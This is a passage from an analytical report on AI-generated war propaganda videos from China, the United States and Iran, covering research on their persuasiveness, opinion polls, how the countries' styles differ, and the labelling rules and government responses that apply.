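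Cruder material can do harm. In April 2016, Haifeng Huang recruited 598 people through a Chinese crowdsourcing website and randomly divided them into four groups (*The Pathology of Hard Propaganda*, 2018). One group read a gushing poem about Xi by a Xinhua editor, with a photograph of a slogan promising CCTV's absolute loyalty to the party. Another read a furious editorial against a property tycoon who had criticised Xi. A third read a report that 95% of overseas viewers were satisfied with CCTV's New Year gala, which Chinese internet users had widely mocked. The fourth group read nothing.

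On a scale from 0 to 1, people who read any of the three messages rated China's overall situation 0.045 lower than the fourth group did. They were also more interested in moving abroad. Yet their willingness to protest was 0.069 lower, which Huang attributes to the power a government shows when it can make everyone sit through such material. The poem lowered ratings of China's situation the most, by 0.085, while the milder gala report hardly changed opinions.

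Huang's messages were all text or photographs, and none was a charming fable, so his results don't show that one would have worked better. He also asked people about their own government, while CCTV's film is meant to make viewers think badly of someone else's, which is probably easier.

By contrast, *The Paradox of Soft Propaganda* (Zhang and Liu, 2025) states in its subtitle that propaganda mixed with entertainment "leads to disengagement". The paper combined two large randomised experiments with an analysis of seven million posts from 96 state-owned media accounts. The Harvard-Yenching Institute, which had hosted the paper, lists it as removed in January 2026, so the finding deserves little weight unless it appears in print.

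Contradictions can also weaken soft propaganda. Official messages reversed after China abandoned its strict Covid-19 controls, and *Twisted Tongue* found that inconsistent soft propaganda lowered people's ratings of how the country had handled the disease. State media faced a smaller contradiction in May 2026, when Xi received Trump in Beijing two months after CCTV had portrayed the United States, and perhaps Trump himself, as a murderous eagle. This probably did little damage, because a change of tone towards a foreign president affects daily life much less than a lockdown does.

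### Viewers abroad

The most striking result in favour of Chinese state media comes from *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience* (2025), a 19-country study by Mattingly, Incerti and colleagues. More than 6,000 people in countries including Kenya, Saudi Arabia and Canada watched Chinese videos, American videos, some of each, or clips about nature. The Chinese videos came from CGTN and the American ones from Voice of America and its sister broadcasters, according to Domino Theory's *Chinese Messaging More Effective Than America's*.

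*Chinese State Media Abroad* (Mazzocco, 2023) reports that 54% of people who watched CGTN's videos preferred China's political system to the American one, compared with 16% of those who watched only nature clips. American videos raised support for the American system by 8 percentage points, partly because it was already high. When people watched videos from both countries, support for China still rose, but by less. Europeans and North Americans remained far less likely to favour China than Africans and Latin Americans.

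A 38-point jump is very large for a few minutes of video, and people's lack of knowledge about China probably explains much of it. In the nature group, 43% thought China had a democratic political system. People who know so little about a country can easily change their minds about it. Most people know much more about the United States, the subject of CCTV's film.

The study also tested different content. According to Mazzocco, CGTN is most persuasive abroad when it covers economic development and good government. None of the characters in the Golden Flow Valley film is Chinese, and it shows no Chinese achievement, so a viewer in Nairobi would learn nothing from it about how China is run. The study dates from 2022 or earlier, when far more people abroad admired the United States.

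A newer experiment much more closely resembles how people come across these videos. For *Foreign influencer operations*, Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly built a copy of TikTok and recruited about 8,600 Americans to use it for four minutes. Some feeds contained only non-political videos, while others included real clips from Chinese state media or from influencers who praise China. One in five participants had to watch every video in full, and the rest could scroll past any of them.

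The researchers had expected both kinds of Chinese content to help China. Among people who could scroll past videos, influencers raised favourability towards China by 0.21 on a four-point scale, but state media lowered it by 0.09. That is a small drop, as if 9 viewers in 100 had moved down one point and the rest had not moved. The drop was the same among people who had to watch everything, but that group was too small to rule out chance. State media also left viewers more upset.

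The researchers attribute the negative effect to clips that criticise the United States or show off Chinese power. A Foreign Ministry response to Trump's tariffs and coverage of anti-Trump protests were among the fifteen clips that did worst. The broadcaster's films do little except criticise the United States, so they may have the same effect.

The results for individual clips, however, do not fit that explanation as neatly. The state media clip with the worst result showed a policeman trying to control monkeys on a country road. One of the influencer videos that did best showed a Chinese person in a Starbucks imitating Trump and eating a persimmon cake. The researchers warn that each person saw several videos, so nobody can be sure which one caused a reaction. Still, the success of the Trump impression suggests that Americans may welcome a joke about their president from a private person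 but not a rebuke from a ministry.

Three other findings bear on Shi's forecast about young people:

- Participants under 30 watched an average of 18% of each state media video, compared with 32% for older people.
- Age made little difference to how much the videos changed opinions.
- No type of video affected whether people signed a petition condemning the Chinese government over the Tiananmen killings of 1989.

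A young viewer who watched 18% of a five-minute film would leave after 54 seconds, long before the merchants escape. The experiment gives no evidence that young Americans are especially easy for Chinese state media to reach, although an animated fight may hold attention better than a ministry briefing, and Shi was talking specifically about AI entertainment.

The comparison with CCTV's film has limits. The participants knew beforehand that they might see content from the Chinese government, so they were probably on their guard, whereas someone who found the subtitled copy on X may not have known who made it. The main questions were about China, but the film mocks the United States. An American could laugh at the eagle and think worse of the war without feeling warmer towards Beijing. The researchers also asked their questions straight after the videos and didn't check later whether the effect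 lasted.

Experiments that make people watch can also find a large effect that hardly ever occurs in ordinary life. Incerti and his co-authors built on work by Egami and colleagues, who found that the people most persuaded by CGTN were the least likely to choose to watch it, while those who did choose it already liked China.

### Does it help that the message is a video, or that AI made it?

Video persuades people only a little better than text. Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues tested 72 clips on 7,609 Americans in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (2021). For each message, a person watched the video, read a detailed transcript or saw neither.

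The researchers measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. Video was 0.26 to 0.28 standard deviations more effective than text at convincing people that the event had really happened. It was only 0.08 more effective at getting them to agree with the message for political advertisements, and 0.11 for clips about Covid-19. An effect of 0.1 would move a person from the middle of public opinion to a position ahead of about 54% of people.

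Video's larger advantage is in convincing people that something really happened, such as a senator making a statement. This doesn't help the Golden Flow Valley film, because viewers know that its vulture military adviser is fictional. CCTV can benefit only from the smaller advantage in persuasion, which may come from music, faces and pace. However, Wittenberg and colleagues tested advertisements and news clips, and a five-minute story might use these elements more effectively than a 30-second advertisement can.

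*The Promise of AI-Generated Video Designs for Survey Experiments in International Relations* (2026) reports an experiment that compared four ways of presenting the same foreign policy scenario: an AI video, a long text with AI pictures, a long text alone and a short text. The video did about as well as the long text alone and marginally worse than the text with pictures, although the researchers had expected it to arouse the strongest feelings and change the most opinions. The short text did worse than the other three on almost every measure.

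This result is evidence against the idea that AI video is especially good at changing people's views of world affairs. But the researchers wanted a realistic, neutral scenario for surveys, while CCTV wanted to make people laugh and get angry. A video with a comic villain could change minds even if a realistic briefing doesn't.

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of AI-written propaganda. It is now mainly of historical interest, because its model, OpenAI's GPT-3, was already old when the results came out. The researchers took six articles from covert Iranian and Russian campaigns, had GPT-3 write new ones on the same subjects, and surveyed 8,221 Americans in December 2021. One of the articles claimed that the United States had attacked Syria to gain control of an oil-rich region, which is close to the story of the black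 iron essence.

Among people who had not read an article on the subject, 24.4% agreed with its main claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version. When a person improved the instructions to GPT-3 and picked the best of three articles it produced, agreement reached 52.7%.

These effects look much bigger than Wittenberg's because the researchers asked only whether people accepted a particular, often unfamiliar claim they had just read in what looked like a news article. Accepting such a claim for the moment is much easier than changing one's view of the United States. The source was also hidden, while CCTV put its name on its film.

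AI's clearest effect on propaganda so far has been to increase its quantity. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines DC Weekly, a fake American news site with links to Russia that began using AI to rewrite other outlets' articles in September 2023. The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level, and readers in a survey experiment found the new articles as persuasive as the old ones. If the same holds for animation, AI would let Xinhua release many more cartoons without making each one more convincing.

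It is harder to say how an AI label affects viewers. In interviews for *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025), Indian creators of political content said they often made their use of AI obvious because it reduced legal and reputational risks and because they wanted to persuade people, not deceive them. They evidently did not think openness would ruin the message.

Warnings can help people resist persuasion by chatbots. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) showed some people a general warning before a chatbot tried to change their minds, and in one study it told others about the chatbot's specific motives as well. An AI label on CCTV's film is weaker than either warning because it discloses only the use of AI, which anyone can see from the talking cats, and not what the broadcaster wants.

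### Can opinion polls show an effect?

Opinion of the United States has fallen sharply. In Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (2026), which covers 42,151 people in 36 countries, China was more popular than the United States in 25 countries and less popular in six. The timing and size of the change both suggest that the videos did not contribute to it.

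| Poll | When | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, Canadians with a favourable view | 2023 | 57% | 14% |
| Gallup, median approval in over 130 countries | 2025 | 31% | 36% |
| Democracy Perception Index, net score | 2025 | −5 | +14 |
| Democracy Perception Index, net score | 19 March–21 April 2026 | −16 | +7 |
| Pew, Canadians with a favourable view | February–May 2026 | 33% | 44% |

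Most of the change in views of the United States came before CCTV's film. Across 20 countries that Pew Research Center has surveyed every year, the median share with a favourable view of the United States fell from 58% in 2023 to 54% in 2024, 48% in 2025 and 36% in 2026. China was already ahead of the United States in Gallup's 2025 ratings. The Alliance of Democracies' *Global democracy poll shows US perception plummets around the world* (2025) reported the same reversal ten months before the film came out.

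Pew also began its 2026 interviews on 8 February, more than five weeks before the release, so some people answered before the film was out. Americans' opinions follow the same pattern. In a survey that started five days after the release, 27% of Americans had a favourable view of China, 6 points more than a year earlier, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans' views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years* (2026). But that share had been rising since 2023, well before the film came out.

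The polls disagree on whether opinion of China rose or fell. Pew found it improving. In the Democracy Perception Index, which subtracts negative views from positive ones, China's score fell from +14 in 2025, as ScienceBlog (2025) reported, to +7 in 2026. Differences in the countries surveyed and the questions asked explain these results better than the animations do, since crediting the animations with the improvement in Pew's poll would also mean blaming them for the decline in the index.

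The subtitled film's early audience on X was also too small to account for the shift in Canadian opinion. Canada has roughly 33 million adults, so the 30-point rise in favourable opinion of China since 2023 represents about ten million people, around ten times the film's worldwide views on X in its first days.

Real events offer a much simpler explanation for America's worsening image. Free Malaysia Today's *Global perceptions of US fall below Russia under Trump* (2026) lists tariffs, the threats to Greenland, a cut in aid to Ukraine, and the Iran war with its effect on oil prices. Yanzhong Huang (2026), in *China Now Outranks the United States in Global Favorability. What Happened?*, gives some credit to China's electric cars, video games and films, but thinks the fall in America's favorability matters more. In Sweden, the share of people who call the United States a reliable partner fell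 from 83% in 2022 to 31%, while the share who say this of China rose by only 15 points. Pew Research Center's report on China's image (2026) likewise attributes China's lead "especially" to worsening opinions of the United States.

Even with better statistics, it would be hard to separate the videos' effect on opinion from the effect of the events they are about. Xinhua mocked the demand for Greenland when Europeans were angry about it, and CCTV released its fable when the war was pushing up fuel prices. Countries where many people watched the videos would probably also be countries where many people disliked the policies.

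Age differences have the same weakness as evidence. In many countries, young adults like China more than older adults do. In Mexico, 70% of people aged 18 to 34 have a favourable view, compared with 44% of those aged 50 and over, and the gap is about as wide in Peru and Colombia, according to Pew Research Center's *Views of China by age* (2026). Shi's idea that young people are open to Chinese viewpoints could explain this, but so could young people equally well be influenced by buying Chinese phones, playing Chinese games or having fewer memories of the Cold War.

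### A test that would answer the question

An experiment could separate the film's effect on opinion from the war's by randomly assigning people to three groups. The first would watch the Golden Flow Valley film. The second would watch a five-minute news report making the same points: that Washington started the war, wasted expensive weapons on cheap drones, bombed a school and is driving traders away from the dollar. The third would watch something unrelated, such as a nature film.

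All three groups would have lived through the same war and tariffs, so any later difference between them would come from what they watched. Comparing the film with the nature clip would show whether the film changes minds, and comparing it with the news report would show whether the cats and the eagle add anything to the argument. The researchers would also need a hand-drawn version to learn what AI itself adds, though AI's advantage is probably mostly in cost and speed, which viewers don't see.

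The questions should cover the United States and China separately, since a film could damage one country's image without improving the other's. They should also cover specific beliefs, such as whether the bombing of the school was deliberate and whether Israel took part in the war. The researchers should also measure behaviour, such as signing a petition or giving money, because *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) points out that effects on attitudes and on behaviour do not always match. They would repeat all these measures three or four weeks later, well beyond the week that Mattingly and Yao covered.

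Such a study would have to be large. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d², where d is the effect in standard deviations. The two constants allow a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. If the film's effect exceeded the news report's by 0.08 standard deviations, the advantage Wittenberg and colleagues found for political video over text, each of the three groups would need about 2,450 people, or 7,350 in all. If three in ten dropped out before the last survey, the researchers would have to start with about 10,500.

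That is not much bigger than the TikTok experiment, and two of that experiment's features would be worth copying. Some participants should be free to scroll away, because a film cannot persuade many people if nobody finishes it. Half the viewers should be told beforehand that CCTV made the film, to show how much the broadcaster's name weakens the film's effect. The researchers would need to repeat the study in several countries, including China and at least one in Latin America, because the 19-country results differed so much by region.

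The Golden Flow Valley film may no longer be the best one to use. After nine months, many people have firm opinions about the war, and some have already seen the film. Researchers would get a clearer result from a new animation about a new dispute if they had their survey ready and could start within days of its release.

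## How do they compare with American and Iranian AI videos?

By the time CCTV released the Golden Flow Valley film, the United States and Iran had been trading memes about the war for two weeks. The American videos mostly celebrated air strikes, while the Iranian ones ridiculed the president who ordered them. China's military also makes videos, mainly about Taiwan, which resemble the American clips more than CCTV's fable does.

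### The White House's strike videos

On 4 March 2026 the White House posted a minute-long video that opened with a scene from the war game Call of Duty and then switched to footage of real strikes on Iran. ABC News reported on the Good Morning America site that nothing in the video showed which footage was real. It had over 58 million views by 9 March, according to *Call of Duty and Top Gun memes* (2026), a Reuters report in The Irish Times. PBS News later reported that the video had been removed.

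Similar clips followed. In one, the cartoon character SpongeBob SquarePants asks "Wanna see me do it again?" between explosions. Others mixed footage of strikes with home runs, football tackles and the game Wii Sports. On 11 March the White House posted an animation in which angry bowling pins, labelled "Iranian Regime Officials", carry a sign about making nuclear weapons. A ball painted with the American flag rolls towards them, and when the pins fall, the video cuts to footage of real bombing.

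An editor with the strike footage and a copy of the game or cartoon could have made most of these clips years ago without AI. The most likely exception is the bowling animation, which Atlanta Black Star's *Trump Tries to Score Points Against a Rival Online* (2026) called "reportedly AI-generated". China's Global Times described the White House videos in general as AI-generated, but the two it discussed in detail were montages of existing films and cartoons.

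The table combines these reports with figures from the newsletter ChinaTalk, where Karuna Nandkumar of the Oxford China Policy Lab and an anonymous co-author compared American and Chinese military videos in August 2026.

| American video | How it was made | Views |
|---|---|---|
| Call of Duty, 4 March | Editing | Over 58 million by 9 March |
| Strikes set to the rap track "Bazooka", 5 March | Editing | 9.4 million |
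| SpongeBob, 5 March | Editing | 3.8 million |
| Bowling pins, 11 March | Animation, reportedly AI, with real strikes | 103 million |
| Wii Sports, 12 March | Editing | No figure |
| Department of War budget video, 14 May | Partly AI | No figure |
| Other White House posts in March, without games or memes | Various | 300,000–400,000 |

The bowling video therefore had roughly 300 times the audience of an ordinary post. That was an extreme case, as the "Bazooka" and SpongeBob clips did about ten to thirty times as well as one. AI was evidently not the main requirement for success, because the Call of Duty video drew tens of millions of views with plain editing.

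The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, used AI more openly. In its May video, Secretary Pete Hegseth argues for a $1.5 trillion budget over animated scenes. Washington Examiner's *Hegseth says $1.5 trillion budget is ‘generational down payment’* (2026) describes a figure in a Covid mask, resembling former President Joe Biden, who appears as Hegseth blames Washington bureaucrats for the state of the arms industry. Later, an Iranian leader on crutches tries to fire a drone and falls over. Nandkumar was unsure whether the department had used AI, but the video's official page, Department of War's *Bureaucracy to Business* (2026), discloses "elements of AI-generated content" that staff had reviewed.

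### Trump's own posts

Trump also shares AI images and videos about the war and other subjects on his personal account. In October 2025 he posted an AI video of himself in a fighter jet, dropping brown waste on American protesters. By late that month, PolitiFact had counted 36 AI posts since his inauguration.

The pace then increased. The Financial Times found at least 75 AI posts in 2026 up to late May, 57 of them in the first three weeks of May (*Inside Donald Trump's AI slopaganda machine*, The Irish Times, 2026). Its cautious method probably missed some. On 9 May, one image showed Trump watching warships burn and another showed Iran's navy at the bottom of the sea.

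The jet video is clearly not news, but some of Trump's later posts are easier to mistake for real footage. By early September he had shared an AI-generated video of bombs hitting oil facilities on Iran's Kharg Island (Cuda (2026), in *Hot Type*). On 15 November he posted a video of American soldiers kneeling in prayer on a runway, which fact-checkers had identified as AI-generated in April, when it was circulating on TikTok (Willis (2026), in *Trump drops ‘absolutely sickening’ AI troop video*). So Trump sometimes shares AI videos made by other people, whereas the Chinese outlets usually publish their own.

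### Iran's toy-brick films and embassy jokes

Explosive Media, a Tehran group of fewer than ten people, made the best-known Iranian videos. The videos imitate the Lego films, with rap lyrics in English and toy versions of Trump and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. In one, Trump falls through a whirl of documents about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The group told the BBC that it chose the style because it was "a world language".

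Toy-brick propaganda is older than the war. 404 Media's *Iran Is Winning the AI Slop Propaganda War* cites a Chinese precedent, "Once Upon a Virus", a 2020 animation that mocked the American response to Covid-19. AI has made such films much faster to produce, and Explosive Media releases at least two a week, according to IranWire.

The group calls itself independent, but its representative admitted to the BBC that the Iranian government was a "customer". Canadian government analysts at RRM Canada judged in *Explosive Media* that the group was probably linked to Saeed Jalili, a senior security official. A man who seems to be one of the group's presenters had worked on Jalili's 2024 presidential campaign, and in June 2025 Jalili's Telegram account directed followers to him at Explosive Media. This is good evidence of a connection, though it doesn't prove that Jalili orders the videos.

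Iran's internet restrictions are another reason to doubt the group's independence. Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS, a human-rights organisation, argued that anyone with enough bandwidth to make and upload such films during the restrictions must be cooperating with the authorities, officially or not. McNeil (2026), who quoted her in *AI-savvy pro-Iran groups troll America with Lego Movie-style propaganda videos*, also reported that state media had reposted some of the group's work.

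Sources sometimes disagree about who made a video. The New Daily's *Iran and China troll Trump with mocking memes* attributes a toy-brick film about Trump, Netanyahu and Satan to Iran's state news agency. The British channel GB News shared what appears to be the same film but attributed it to state television, while RRM Canada credits Explosive Media.

RRM Canada estimated that the toy-brick videos reached at least 83 million people in March, and probably about 200 million. The analysts call the lower number "users" in one place and "views" in another, so it is unclear which it counts. They found that only about 4% of the views came from Russia or Iran, although state accounts in both countries had helped to launch the first video.

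Iranian diplomats used a similar style. Sikora and Bodnar (2026), in *Iran's diplomats launch a meme war*, compared the activity of about 150 official accounts on X in the 50 days before the war began and the 50 days after. Posts rose from 10,500 to 40,000 and average views per post from about 5,000 to 22,000, which raised total views from 55 million to 896 million.

The most-viewed embassy post, with 24.1 million views, was an AI video of Jesus slapping Trump into a pit of fire. The embassy in South Africa posted a German creator's AI song about the blockade. But Global Times was wrong to attribute all 896 million views to AI satire, because the total includes plain text posts. When Trump demanded that Iran open the Strait of Hormuz, the embassy in Zimbabwe replied "We've lost the keys" and got 6.9 million views.

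These audiences are much larger than the known foreign audience for CCTV's film, whose subtitled copy drew just over a million views on X in its first days. Iran had some advantages, since it was fighting the war, posted constantly and put Trump himself in the jokes.

### The Chinese military's videos

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), held large exercises around Taiwan on 29 and 30 December 2025. During the exercises, the command responsible for the area released an AI-generated montage in which sharks become submarines, honeybees become drones and wolves become four-legged robots. The weapons point towards Taiwan, and a swarm of humanoid robots joins the march. In the closing slogan, the command promises to cut off the path to independence.

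Another clip from the same command had no obvious need for AI. "So Close, So Beautiful, Go to Taipei Anytime" borrows a slogan that encourages people to visit Hebei, the province around Beijing, at the weekend. Fighter jets and warships approach Taiwan to a bouncy pop song, with captions in the style of a travel video. One reads, in Nandkumar's translation, "Wow, Taiwan Province seen through the clouds is so beautiful." When a second jet arrives, the caption is a greeting to a friend.

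The clip received 978,000 views on the video site Bilibili and 96,000 likes on WeChat, where more ordinary clips of the exercise received about 3,000. Taiwan's major news outlets also covered it immediately, so the threat reached people in Taipei even though the pun and the song suit mainland viewers.

Global Times had released an even sweeter video in September 2025, showing cartoon pigs swaying on ballistic missiles in a military parade to a children's song about being a piglet. By May 2026 it had over 100,000 views, more than 100 times as many as other clips from around then. As recently as 2022, the PLA had accompanied its Taiwan exercises with a music video of soldiers vowing to defend every river and mountain.

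### The main differences

| | American government | Iranian officials and allies | Chinese state media | Chinese military |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Authorship** | Open | Open for embassies; disputed for Explosive Media | Open | Open |
| **Main audience** | Americans | People abroad, especially in the West | China and abroad | Mainland China, with a warning to Taiwan |
| **Target** | Iran and Trump's opponents | Trump, Netanyahu | Washington | Supporters of Taiwanese independence |
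| **Tone** | Triumphant | Scornful, sometimes gruesome | Satirical and moralising | Cute, with a threat |
| **Real footage** | Central to the March clips | Absent from most toy-brick scenes | Absent from CCTV's film | Apparently used in the Taipei clip |
| **Factual claims** | Few, but some fake scenes look real | Many, including false ones | Few direct claims; real events altered | Few |
| **Criticism at home** | Loud and public | Dangerous | Hard to see | Hard to see |

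The American videos make unusually little effort to persuade foreigners. An analyst told the Irish broadcaster RTÉ that they resembled the continuation of a domestic political campaign, whereas Iran was fighting "a global war". A former aide to President George W. Bush thought the White House was aiming at young men, many of whom had voted for Trump in 2024. The clips still reached people abroad, where Iranian and Chinese outlets could cite them as evidence of American callousness.

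Real footage can also mislead. Reuters found that the White House's TikTok video of the war, set to the song "Macarena", used older stock pictures of aircraft. The video had more than 18 million views.

Explosive Media distorted the facts most. One video showed Iranian forces capturing an American airman, although US officials said special forces had rescued him on 4 April. Others showed airports and power stations in the Gulf in ruins, when most had suffered limited damage. At least one American TikTok influencer treated the videos as reporting and told her viewers they had been "shockingly accurate so far". When the BBC suggested to the group that its videos used antisemitic tropes, such as Netanyahu drinking blood, its representative said the videos were anti-Zionist.

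Chinese and Iranian AI videos treat the attack on the girls' school in Minab differently. Local officials said the attack killed 168 people, mostly children. Trump at first suggested that Iran might be responsible, but a US military investigation found that an American Tomahawk missile had hit the school because of a targeting error. An AI clip reportedly from Iran's embassy in China attacks Trump for lying about it and shows gremlins in his head urging him on. The clip invents his words, but he did make a false statement about the attack. CCTV's classroom scene omits his denial and implies that the US hit the school on purpose, which the investigation did not find.

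### Do all three governments make war look light?

Nandkumar and her co-author argue that American and Chinese military publicity is converging. They say both governments face publics with little appetite for war and use jokes, music and games to make armed force seem easy and clean. Platforms in both countries reward short, funny videos, and AI makes them cheap to make. The Department of War's May video and the PLA's December montage both show swarms of cartoon drones with similar shapes and movements.

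In Iran's videos, Explosive Media turns missile attacks into a toy-brick musical and boasts in a rap of reducing American bases to rubble. Viewers can enjoy the song without thinking about the people on those bases. In the Chinese, American and Iranian videos, entertainment makes violence by the viewer's own side easier to watch.

The comparison works best between the White House and the PLA, because CCTV's film and many of the Iranian videos make parts of the war look terrible. The BBC found that the toy-brick films show dying children, and CCTV's film shows a bombed school. A better argument is that governments make their own use of force look light and their enemy's look cruel. China was not fighting in Iran, so it could condemn that war in March, three months after presenting its own threat to Taiwan as a holiday.

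The American strike clips also differ morally from the Taipei video. The White House made entertainment from actual attacks, in which people may have died, while the PLA joked about a war that has not happened. The PLA's video may do more harm in the long run if it makes an invasion easier to accept, but that is a prediction, and Nandkumar's evidence about Chinese leaders' motives is thin.

### Does censorship make the Chinese case different?

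The best argument that the videos differ starts with how people reacted to the White House clips. The actor Ben Stiller objected to the use of his film *Tropic Thunder* and wrote that "War is not a movie." Cardinal Blase Cupich, the archbishop of Chicago, said the government was treating Iranians' suffering as a backdrop for entertainment, according to an AP report in The Republic. Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat, complained that "Real people are dying" (Washington Examiner's *White House's bombastic Iran war media blitz breaks from precedent, shocking critics*).

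In April, an AI picture of Trump as a Jesus-like healer also drew criticism from his own side. It angered Christian conservatives and an official in his administration, and the post was taken down (Al Yafai, *Slopaganda Comes of Age*, 2026). Xinhua's caged-doves clip also disappeared from the Chinese embassy's account, but there was no comparable public argument to explain why.

No Chinese bishop or film star is known to have objected to the pigs on the missiles, though Nandkumar concedes that censorship may explain the lack of complaints. The New Daily, citing CNN, reported that censors let AI videos ridiculing Trump spread widely in China. They would probably treat a Chinese user's equally rude cartoon about Xi very differently.

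Global Times' own account of AI war videos is similarly one-sided. In June it asked which tactics "both the US and Iran" had used and warned that memes were obscuring the human cost of the conflict. CCTV had released its film three months earlier, and Global Times had published its missile pigs animation nine months earlier.

Iran also censors its people, and the contrast between the message to Americans and conditions at home is even sharper there. Explosive Media's representative spoke to the BBC through special "journalist internet" during a shutdown that kept most Iranians offline. Earlier in the year, the authorities had killed thousands of protesters. The group presented Iran to Americans as the defender of "everyone your system ever wronged" at a time when Iranians could hardly respond.

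Free speech did not stop the American videos either. The White House's communications director praised them as "banger videos". In July, Trump was still posting scenes of explosions, and a spokeswoman told Axios that he would "never apologize" for honouring American troops (*Trump revels in fire and might while selling the Iran war's end*, 2026). Critics could embarrass the White House, and voters could and did punish the president's party in November, though the videos were hardly their main complaint.

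Censorship greatly affects what a government risks by publishing such a video, but has much less effect on how the video looks. The convergence argument is right about the shared techniques, but it is weaker as a comparison of political systems, because an American who hates the bowling-pin video can say so under the same post.

### Is the film "slopaganda"?

Journalists often call this material "slopaganda", a blend of "propaganda" and "slop", the usual insult for poor AI content. The philosophers Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard coined the word in *Slopaganda* (2025), a year before the war. They used it for unwanted AI-generated content that serves propaganda, and were concerned with the scale, scope and speed that AI makes possible.

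Two of them, Mark Alfano and Michał Klincewicz, applied the word to the White House and toy-brick videos in a 2026 article in Asia Times. They pointed out that nobody believes a plastic Trump is plotting with a plastic Satan. Such a video expresses a feeling and is meant to attach it to a person or country. This explains the Golden Flow Valley film well, since CCTV wants viewers to connect the United States with a greedy eagle and doesn't need them to believe the eagle exists.

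It is less clear whether the film counts as slop. An expert meeting described in Columbia IGP's *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (2026) found no agreed definition. A July 2026 journal article, also called *Slopaganda*, limits the term to low-effort content that people spread in large quantities. Trump's 57 AI posts in three weeks fit that description much better than a five-minute fable with a plot, a pun in the title and an ending from classical Chinese. "Unwanted" also fits the film poorly, since it won nearly a million likes within hours.

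The propaganda scholar Emma Briant told the BBC that "slopaganda" understates the power of Explosive Media's "highly sophisticated" videos. "AI propaganda" is a more accurate term for CCTV's film, and it implies nothing about the film's quality.

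## What rules and government responses apply?

No Chinese, American or European rule prohibits a Chinese state outlet from publishing an openly AI-made cartoon about the United States. China requires such a cartoon to carry an AI label, while the European Union requires a visible label only on realistic content. The US government has mostly told its diplomats to respond.

### China's labelling rules

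China's rules on labeling AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), an English translation in a database of AI laws, describes two kinds of label. Viewers can see or hear the first kind, which on a video goes on the opening screen or around the player. The second is hidden in the file's metadata and includes a reference number and the name or code of the company that provided the AI service.

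Platforms have to check uploads for the hidden label. If they find one, they add a notice that the content is AI-generated. If they find none but the user declares that they used AI, the notice says the content may be AI-generated. If the user declares nothing but the platform detects traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected AI-generated content.

Users must declare any AI content they publish, and nobody may maliciously remove, alter or hide a label. A user can ask an AI service for clips without a visible label, but the service must first explain the user's duties and then keep a record for at least six months. This suits film-makers, who can edit dozens of these clips together and label the finished film once.

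Companies adapted quickly to China's AI labeling rules. Zhipu AI's chatbot began showing an "AI-generated" notice and adding a disclaimer to copied text, according to Caixin's *China enforces AI content labeling rules to curb misuse* (2025), and platforms including Douyin also took steps to comply.

The Golden Flow Valley film has an AI label on its title card and appears in a column called "AI strange tales". The labelling measures require users to declare AI content, with no exception for satire. They cover only disclosure, so they don't restrict how one-sided a correctly labelled film can be.

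### What may private users mock?

Other Chinese rules do restrict content. On 1 January 2026, the national broadcasting regulator began a month-long campaign against AI remixes of television dramas. It targeted remixes of dramas based on China's four great classical novels, on history and revolution, and on heroes and role models, according to CGTN's *China launches campaign to curb abusive use of AI-altered videos* (2025). One well-known remix turned the Monkey King, the hero of *Journey to the West*, into a grotesque figure with vulgar lines. Cao (2026), in *AI 'remix' videos may violate law*, reported concerns about copyright and misleading young viewers.

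Platforms removed more than 23,000 videos in the first month and penalised over 100 accounts. They had removed nearly 29,000 videos by 31 March, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 9)* (2026), so the clean-up was still going on when CCTV released its own AI film.

The copyright argument is reasonable, but copyright alone does not explain why the campaign singled out revolutionaries and heroes. People's Daily (2026) insisted that the campaign was not "one-size-fits-all" and advised creators not to distort or mock classic works or public figures without permission. Read literally, that advice would rule out most cartoons of Trump, yet censors have let AI videos ridiculing him spread widely.

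The risk to private users therefore depends heavily on whom they mock. They can safely portray the United States as an eagle in a crown, but a remix that mocks a revolutionary hero may be taken down, and since 2021 insulting heroes and martyrs has been a crime that carries up to three years in prison. The spoof AP report that circulated on WeChat in November was riskier than the eagle but less risky than mocking a hero, because it borrowed the party's language but was nominally about America.

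CCTV's scarecrow scene resembles an episode in *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, one of the four classic novels. But the campaign was about altered television dramas, and CCTV seems to have borrowed only the idea of the episode.

### The State Department's cable

On 30 March 2026, twelve days after the film came out, The Guardian revealed a cable from Secretary of State Marco Rubio to American embassies and consulates. Current and former officials confirmed it was genuine, according to *Rubio Instructs State Department To Actively Combat Adversarial Information Warfare* (2026), a policy brief from the Washington think tank FDD. Satter (2026), in *Marco Rubio urges US diplomats to use X to fight ‘anti-American propaganda’*, quotes the cable's warning of a "direct threat to U.S. national security", which the AP attributed to recent "cables". The cable was about anti-American propaganda in general,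 and there is no sign that CCTV's film prompted it.

*The State Department's X Directive and the End of Platform Independence* (Klonick, 2026) lists the five goals Rubio set: countering hostile messages, widening access to information, exposing adversaries' behaviour, supporting sympathetic local voices and "telling America's story". The last closely resembles Xi's slogan. Embassies were to recruit local influencers and community leaders to spread American-funded messages that would feel local. If those influencers do not disclose the funding, viewers will not know who paid for the messages, as with undisclosed Chinese sponsorship.

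The cable also contained instructions for diplomats to work with the Pentagon's psychological operations units, which traditionally try to influence enemy soldiers. According to Satter, these units used fake accounts during Trump's first term to cast doubt on China's Covid-19 vaccine, despite objections from American diplomats. Washington condemns covert influence operations of this kind when others run them.

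Rubio recommended exposing fakes with Community Notes, an X feature that lets users add context to other people's posts. According to Satter, the department said it would use "every tool in our diplomatic toolkit" while protecting Americans' free expression. Nothing in these accounts of the cable suggests that it included a request for platforms to remove foreign cartoons.

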